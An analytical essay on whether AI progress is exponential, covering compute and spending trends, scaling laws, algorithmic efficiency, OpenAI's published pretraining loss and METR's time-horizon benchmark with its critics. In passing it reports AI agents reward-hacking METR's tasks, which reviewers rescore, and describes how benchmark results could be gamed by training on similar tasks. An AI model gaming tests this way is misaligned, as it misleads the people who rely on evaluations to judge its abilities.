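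On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Sam Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. Altman was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. He said he expected to need limits on how fast and how far that process may go.

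Both men lead companies that gain when investors and customers believe in rapid progress. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the pro-growth Faster, Please!, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Calls for a slowdown don't look like ordinary salesmanship, though a slowdown could suit a company that is ahead, as Karpf thinks Anthropic is. These interests don't make the claim false, but they are a reason to rely on measurements that outsiders can check.

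### What the sceptics dispute

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticizes the habit of assuming a trend will continue because it has held so far. He calls this the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby born at 7.5 pounds may double its weight in its first four months, but if it kept doubling at that rate, it would weigh a trillion pounds soon after its twelfth birthday. Marcus suggests that a shortage of chips or energy could slow AI progress, as could the difficulty of tasks whose answers no software can check.

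He is right that exponential growth has to end, and the proponents agree. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue curve "can't go on forever". They disagree about when growth will slow, and the baby comparison doesn't help much with that, because we know how much adults weigh but nobody knows of a comparable limit for AI.

Marcus also objects to how progress is measured, and these objections would hold even if the trend continued. METR's headline figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which he considers far too low a success rate for dependable work. The tasks are also about software, and he accepts that AI has become very good at coding, but not that this shows general intelligence. A year earlier, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* that ranking tasks by how long they take people "simply doesn't make much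 sense". Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade, so it's unclear where songwriting should go on the chart. If the measure is arbitrary, we learn little from its doubling. Fox, who defends the chart, replies that the trend is still exponential at 80% success, and that software deserves special attention because better coding can speed up AI research itself.

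Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, whose effects arrive through a series of slow steps. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four steps: the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, early adoption, and adaptation by people and organisations. His examples of the first three are language models, code editors that use them, and individuals who make simple apps. Model evaluations concern the first step and, he says, don't measure whether products are useful.

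In the dialogue *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises Narayanan's argument that a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before its developers can fix the failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. Someone can hold this view and still accept that benchmark results are improving exponentially.

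### Inputs, performance and effects

"AI progress" can refer to inputs such as compute, data, money and research effort. It can also refer to models' measured performance on defined tasks, or to effects in the world such as revenue, productivity and scientific discoveries. Growth in one does not establish growth in another, because the rates at which compute becomes ability and ability becomes results can change.

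People often conflate them. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, wrote on his blog Windows on Theory (2026) that "exponential improvements in capabilities" are most visible in METR's graph but also clear in other measures, including revenue. But a company's revenue can rise because more customers discover an unchanged product. People also conflate different measures of performance. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months, when the doubling was in the length of certain software tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that even task length grows much more slowly in the companies' records of their own research work than the benchmark trends suggest.

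Amodei told Patel that what models can do grows on one fast exponential, and their spread through the economy follows another, downstream of the first. A large firm has to get legal approval, check security and change how its staff work, so it adopts a coding tool months later than an individual programmer. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, also says that adoption can stall for "human reasons" while models improve, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"*.

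Patel suspects this explanation is too convenient. Companies pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages, and they hire people all the time even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI system could read a firm's entire message history in minutes, and the firm could copy one that had already worked well. If models were really as capable as good employees, he argues, firms would find them easier to bring in than people. Slow adoption would then be evidence that the models still lack something the tests don't measure. Amodei replied that the obstacles are real and don't all come from the models. Both explanations can be partly true, and adoption figures alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

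The work that AI doesn't speed up also limits its effects. If writing code takes up a third of the time on a software project, an AI that wrote it instantly would make the project only 1.5 times as fast, and any further speedup would have to come from the other two-thirds. In other cases, the effects can come suddenly. A firm that needs 99% reliability may ignore years of improvement and then adopt a system quickly once it passes that mark.

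Anthropic's revenue shows how fast an effect can grow, and why it can't keep growing that fast for long. Amodei said it rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Growing tenfold a year means doubling about every 3.6 months. Four more years at that rate would bring revenue to between $90 trillion and $100 trillion, nearly as much as the whole world now produces in a year. Amodei guessed that growth would start to slow in 2026.

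## Growth in computing power, data and algorithms

The inputs to AI are easier to measure than its abilities. A company that trains a large model has to buy or rent chips and power them for months, which leaves evidence in company accounts, building permits and satellite images. The non-profit research institute Epoch AI uses such evidence to estimate how fast the inputs are growing, and its *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the current rates.

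### Compute and spending

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training data. Meta published the parameter and token counts for Llama 3.1 405B, which give 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. When a company keeps these counts secret, analysts have to estimate how many chips it used, for how long, and at what share of their full speed.

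Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold), or about 10,000-fold in total. The trend began long before ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for AI models in general has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
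| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Length of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 1.4× | 2.1 years |

The rates fit together fairly well. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance, compute grows 5.2-fold. (The periods differ, so the close match is partly luck.)

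Individual companies' accounts show similar growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Growth in computing power, data and algorithms provides the clearest exponentials in AI. Operations and dollars are well-defined units, so doubling has a clear meaning, and the growth in compute has lasted for well over a decade. But these trends measure effort, and a better model doesn't always take more effort. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the training that follows pretraining and applied it to a smaller model.

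### What more compute buys

The most direct return on compute is a lower loss, the average penalty for failing to predict the next token. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls as a power of its compute, and that similar laws hold for data and parameters. Researchers now usually write the law for compute as

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is compute and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss.

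Exponential growth in compute produces steady but small reductions in loss. If the exponent α is 0.05, which is towards the low end of published estimates, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a cut of about 11%. Each further tenfold increase cuts 11% of what is left, so a reducible loss of 1 falls to 0.891, then 0.794, then 0.708. Halving it requires 2^(1/0.05), or about a million, times the compute, which would take more than eight years even if compute grew fivefold a year.

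The compute needed to halve the reducible loss depends heavily on the exponent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) obtained 0.093 in their own experiments and cite 0.154 from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different data and a different way of cutting text into tokens. At 0.154, halving the loss takes only about 90 times the compute.

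Hoffmann's team also corrected Kaplan's advice on how to use additional compute. They found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use about 10 times as many parameters and 10 times as much data. This became known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model the team trained to test it. Kaplan's team had recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. As Gundlach and colleagues recount, later researchers traced this error partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments, which shows that a scaling law can fit its own data very well and still be misleading when extrapolated.

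Sam Altman gave an optimistic reading of these laws in a February 2025 essay, "Three Observations". He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, intelligence grows only linearly while compute grows exponentially, like the "log-linear" contest results that Amodei described. (For a small exponent α, C^(−α) is close to 1 − α ln C, so a power law and a logarithm look much alike over a modest range.) Altman was optimistic because he also thought that each extra step of intelligence has far more economic value than the one before.

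The philosopher Toby Ord calls the same facts the "scaling paradox". AI has improved impressively through scaling, yet the scaling laws show very poor returns, because small reductions in error require huge increases in compute. Ord and Altman mostly agree about the arithmetic. They disagree about how much a small reduction in error is worth, which cannot be determined from the formula because it contains no information about what the model can do.

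A small fall in average loss can accompany a large gain on tasks, partly because most tokens have little effect on whether an answer is right. Suppose one token in every hundred determines whether an answer is right, and a better model raises the probability of the correct token from 10% to 90%. The model now gets most answers right, and the loss on that token falls from 2.30 to 0.11. If nothing else changes, the average loss over all hundred tokens falls by only 0.022.

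Long tasks also magnify small improvements. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 13% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37%. This calculation is too simple, since real agents can often notice and correct mistakes, but it shows how a modest change in reliability can make a task practical. A fall in loss may not have this effect, since it could come from better predictions of punctuation.

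### Doing more with the same compute

Developers also find ways to reach a given level of performance with less compute. Researchers call these gains algorithmic efficiency, although better training data also contributes to them. If this year's methods need a quarter of the operations that last year's needed to reach the same benchmark score, efficiency has risen fourfold. Multiplying this gain by the compute actually used gives "effective compute", the amount the older methods would have needed for the same result.

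In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho describes two ways to estimate how fast algorithms improve. One is to find models that reached the same level of performance at different dates and measure how quickly the necessary compute fell. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and time across many models. Central estimates run from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year, with very wide error bars. Raw comparisons between models can imply absurd rates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Compounded over 12 months, that is 5¹², or about 244 million-fold a year.

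Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold. If compute itself grows fivefold a year, effective compute could be growing anywhere from 10-fold to 250-fold a year. Because growth in effective compute is not well measured, unlike growth in compute itself, any calculation of what each unit of effective compute has achieved is very uncertain.

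In 2024, Epoch AI estimated a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from. They replaced newer components of a small transformer (the 2017 network design on which most language models are based) with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the changes they tested, including the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, reduced the compute needed at that scale by a factor of only 7.9.

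Much of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. Suppose an old method's reducible loss falls as C^(−α) and a new one's falls faster, as C^(−β), and count compute in multiples of the point where the two curves cross. The new method can match the old one at compute C while using only C^(α/β), which makes it more efficient by a factor of

C / C^(α/β) = C^(1 − α/β)

If α is 80% of β, the new method is 4 times as efficient at 1,000 times the crossing point, and 63 times as efficient at a billion times that point. Near the crossing point it has hardly any advantage, so a researcher with a small budget might discard it.

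Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared transformers with LSTMs. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they accounted for a 3,360-fold gain, or 11.7 doublings. More than 10 of those doublings came from switching to transformers and replacing Kaplan's recipe with Hoffmann's, both of which matter more at larger scale. Ho points out that this is a long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations and the 2023 budgets were around 10²².

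The measured growth in efficiency depends on which older design is used for comparison, which complicates any claim that it is exponential. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers invented nothing for several years and trained the same design on ever more compute, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at 2-fold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that AI companies probably compare each new model with last year's methods. In a hypothetical example, Davidson finds that this comparison gives a gain of about 3-fold, or 2.5-fold after removing the effect of extra compute, which is a much smaller distortion. Davidson's reply seems right for year-on-year figures, but not for estimates that start from 2012.

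Data may matter more than algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of published model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data reduced the computation needed 12-fold and the newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than 2-fold a year, far below Ho's best guess for the frontier. Small models may benefit unusually from clean data because they have little spare capacity. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the design work, much of which stops very large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, a benefit that a small experiment can't detect.

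Customers see some of this progress as lower prices. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. At those rates, the price halves every five weeks to four months. Altman's figure of 40-fold, mentioned earlier, is well within this range. Cheaper chips and competition also lower prices, so prices fall faster than the amount of compute required. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites one attempt to exclude both effects, which left an efficiency gain of about 3-fold a year.

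### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Until recently, outsiders knew a lot about frontier companies' inputs but little about the loss their models reached. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of loss for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. The accompanying essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), proposes loss as a common measure that companies could use to set safety standards.

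The record gives log-perplexity, another name for loss. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) gives the example of a model that has read "I really like" and assigns a probability of 0.4 to the next word, "chocolate", for a penalty of −ln 0.4, or 0.92. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The table uses the values listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and converts each into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave the correct token.

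| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

That probability rose by only 10 percentage points between the first ChatGPT and models capable of groundbreaking mathematics. Training after pretraining contributed to the new abilities, but the table still shows that abilities can change enormously while loss changes little. The scale also can't be used to predict which abilities models will have at 0.70.

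*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to log-perplexity, which fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law with steady growth in compute, the yearly declines would instead get smaller, because each year removes a fixed share of a shrinking remainder. Unless the measurements are misleading, something other than the usual growth in compute must have changed.

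The simplest explanation may be that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow period was unusually slow and the fast one unusually fast, and the average over both is a better guide than either. The loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year. The fast rate can't last long in any case, because it would bring the loss from 0.76 to zero in about five years, and a model with zero loss would have to predict every token of unseen code with certainty.

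There are also doubts about the data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but tokenizers can distort the numbers. If a model gives a one-token word a probability of 1/4, the loss is 1.39. If the same word is split into two tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, the average loss per token is 0.69, although the model has predicted the word equally well. For this reason, Davidmanheim warns in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) against comparing OpenAI's figures directly with those of Anthropic, whose models use more tokens per word.

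Pretraining loss also does not measure what models learn after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and use tools. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

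Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure progress that pretraining loss doesn't capture, using reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Closed models may behave differently. Even so, a flat loss curve is poor evidence that AI has stalled, and a sevenfold acceleration in loss improvement doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

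### What could slow the inputs

Epoch AI expects the main input trends to continue through 2030, though some parts look harder to sustain than others. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a company that waits can start with better chips and methods and may finish with a better model. It estimates that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep up the same growth.

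The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fivefold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year, and a 25% share would reach 100% in two years. The companies also need chips to serve customers, whose demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

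Power supply and construction delay growth more than they cap it. The largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, and take around two years to build. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would be around 6 million by then, so the trend will slow unless another company builds a larger site.

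Companies would run out of money fairly quickly at these growth rates. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on compute. If that grew fourfold a year for three more years, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year. Investors would fund this only if they expected revenue on a similar scale.

Growth in data is harder to judge. Patel and Han point out that nobody is producing a second internet's worth of text, and that developers can filter the existing text only so many times. Developers also train on model-written text, but Patel and Han did not test how far this can replace new human writing. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

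Slower growth in compute would probably slow efficiency gains too. If the best methods help mainly at larger scale, developers who can't scale up will benefit less from the methods they already have and find it harder to recognise new ones.

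## How long a task AI can complete: METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures what a model can get done, which compute and loss do not. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of time horizons against release dates is now probably the best-known evidence for exponential progress. Transformer's critical piece *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

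### From tasks to a trend line

METR starts with a suite of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The tasks require no inside knowledge of a company or its code. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they take people from a few seconds to many hours. One of the longer tasks, described in a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

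METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They average about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A typical task gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people finish in one hour and four hours, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. When a task has too few valid timings, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of such tasks at 29% in the suite that METR used for most of 2026.

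METR then connects the AI model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop, and starts six independent runs of each task. Reviewers look for runs that involved reward hacking and rescore them. They also check that the model had enough tokens to finish.

From the successes and failures, METR estimates how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It fits a logistic curve:

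P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t grows. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number z into a probability. When t equals h, z is 0 and σ(z) is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. Each doubling of t lowers z by β.

Suppose h is 60 minutes, meaning the model completes one-hour tasks half the time, and β is 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so z is −1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five. For σ(z) to equal 0.8, z has to be ln 4, or 1.386. Dividing z by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 60 minutes halved 2.31 times is about 12 minutes.

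Real models have similar slopes. On METR's first suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). The ratio of the two horizons, about 5.5, implies a β of 0.56.

The last step is to plot log₂ h against release date for the models that were at the frontier when they came out, and fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. Because the earlier steps do not use release dates, the method does not force horizons to grow exponentially, or to grow at all. Nguyen and Fithian, who recalculate many of METR's individual horizons, make the same point and do not challenge the growth.

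### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often take it to mean that the AI can work on its own for two hours. An agent that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person. The task must also be one connected piece of work. METR considers solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems to be a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the work splits easily among many people or many copies of a model.

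The people METR times are also new to each task. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knew the project would probably be faster, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of that employee's normal work.

The 50% is an average over tasks, and the model's chance of success on any one of them is often close to 0% or 100%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if success depended only on the model and the length of the task. Rerunning an agent after it fails will therefore help less often than it would if each task had a 50%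 chance of success, and a user who learns which tasks a model can do may get much better than even odds.

### The first two suites

The original suite, TH1, had 170 tasks. METR found that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, starting from GPT-2, whose horizon was about a second. In January 2026, METR released a second version, described in its *Time Horizon 1.1*. The new version added 73 tasks and revised 53 others. It also removed 15, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the tasks were easy to reward-hack. The brackets in the table show 95% intervals.

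| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Models measured | 33 | 14 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, with TH1 figures for the oldest models |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Horizon of GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
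| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year. With a doubling time of 131 days the factor is 6.9, and with 89 days it is 17.

The trends since 2023 are based on mostly the same models in both versions, and METR attributes the steeper slope in TH1.1 to changes in those models' estimated horizons. On the new suite, the older models' estimates fell and the newer ones' rose, which steepens the trend. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, a gap of 986 days, the horizon doubled 5.7 times under TH1 (every 172 days) and 6.5 times under TH1.1 (every 151 days). These figures use only the two end points, so they differ from METR's, which use all the models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence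 of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. It also switched to different software for running the agents, but that had much less influence. Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, did a little better with the old software.

The doubling time differs by 34 days between the two suites, even though the sets of models largely overlap, which gives a rough idea of how much the choice of tasks matters. Some of the accelerations that commentators have read into the chart are about that large. The results within each suite are better evidence of acceleration, since both suites give a much shorter doubling time after 2024 than after 2023. But the post-2024 figures are based on fewer models, and METR gives no confidence interval for either.

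### Outgrowing the suite

A logistic curve is well determined when a model succeeds on many tasks and fails on many others. By early 2026 the best models failed on so few that the 50% point depended heavily on the fitted slope, β. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and the suite has hardly any longer ones. The horizon is about 5 hours if β is 0.6, but about 11 hours if β is 0.4. Determining which slope is right requires long tasks, which METR lacked.

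The estimates have wide error bars. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval on TH1 ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours. The additional long tasks in TH1.1 narrowed it to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, Cotra (2026) does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite was nearly saturated and the human times for its longest tasks were often guesses.

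On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected an error in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters from becoming extreme, and its published horizons fell. Such an error can matter a lot for a model that passes most of the suite's tasks. Penalizing the slope flattens the curve, and for such a model a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, as in the example above.

In April, the journalist Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The obvious remedy is to add more long tasks and time people doing them, but this is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists complete each of 50 tasks lasting 32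 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of their time and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from TH2, a harder suite that includes tasks with much longer estimated human times than those in the original. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, between the two recent rates from TH1.1. This roughly confirms the faster trend on harder tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

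That level is lower than the old figures would imply. Opus 4.6 came out about nine months before the TH2 results. Starting at its 12 hours and doubling every 3.6 months would give about 68 hours by November, or more than a week and a half of full-time work. The gap may come from the change of tasks or from the very large uncertainty in the 12-hour figure, so it doesn't by itself show that progress slowed. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

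### Few tasks, and fewer timed ones

In TH1, only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range where the horizons of most leading 2025 models fell. *How to game the METR plot* argues that one or two more successes in this range could raise a model's horizon significantly. A developer who wanted a longer horizon could therefore collect prompts about machine learning and cybersecurity and train on them.

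METR largely accepts the first half of this. About nine months after the measure's launch, one of its main developers at METR wrote that the error bars had usually been a factor of two in each direction. Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, and he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He saw little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

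He argues that the slope of the long-run trend, and so its doubling time, would hardly change even if the newest model's horizon were twice what it should be. The tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, which is more than 13 doublings, so the error would account for only one doubling out of about 13. This is a good answer for the whole period since 2019, but it is weaker for the recent acceleration. The roughly 700 days from the start of 2024 to the end of November 2025 contain 7.9 doublings at 89 days each. Removing one raises the doubling time to about 101 days.

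Training aimed at the benchmark is harder to rule out. The same METR researcher concedes that developers can use any automatically graded task for reinforcement learning. To avoid overestimating what models can do in practice, METR would need to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do, which would be difficult for a non-profit.

The human times are a separate weakness. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. An error that affected every task equally would shift all the horizons without changing the doubling time. But Tom Cunningham raised the concern within METR that the estimates for long tasks might be systematically too high or too low. Since only recent models can do those tasks, such an error would distort the recent slope in particular.

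*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how uncertainty in the human times affects the final results. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, and dropping that assumption widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which suggest that a task takes longer than the successes alone imply, raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

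The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong. This possible bias remains untested because the data aren't public.

Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's tasks, going from 2 minutes of human time to 30 hardly makes a task harder for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. METR's curve can't fit this flat stretch. Their more flexible curve, which has the same shape for every model, predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's method did. It changed the estimates most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. These are mostly older models, so the revision affects the middle of the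 chart more than its most recent part. The flat stretch also bears on whether a doubled horizon means a doubled capability.

### Success half the time

Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is too low for dependable work, and most users would probably raise the same objection first. METR agrees that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate every shorter task. Some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also does not halve the work of supervision, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to sort out.

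METR finds that the 80% horizon has grown at a very similar rate, and it expects the same at higher success rates. But this agreement is less informative than it looks, because the curve has only two parameters. If every model had the same β, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon (one-fifth, in the example with β = 0.6), and the two would have to double at the same rate. METR fits a separate β for each model, so the rates can differ, but it cautions that the 80% figures are not fully independent estimates. Improvement on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because it makes the curve flatter.

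Current task suites can't be used to measure a 99% horizon. METR estimates that this would take around 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. The evidence for exponential growth is therefore good at the level of reliability where a tool saves some effort, but mostly missing at the level where people would stop checking its work.

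### Cleaner than real work

METR needs tasks that software can score, which rules out a lot of ordinary work because jobs usually involve other people, unclear goals and results that no program can grade. Even within its own suite, METR found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks. They also performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Companies' records of their own AI use are consistent with these findings.

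METR's choice of tasks may also make the horizon too high as a measure of work in general. Like other benchmark designers, METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two. It tries to make them equally fair to people and models, but kinds of work that look hopeless for AI are still less likely to be included.

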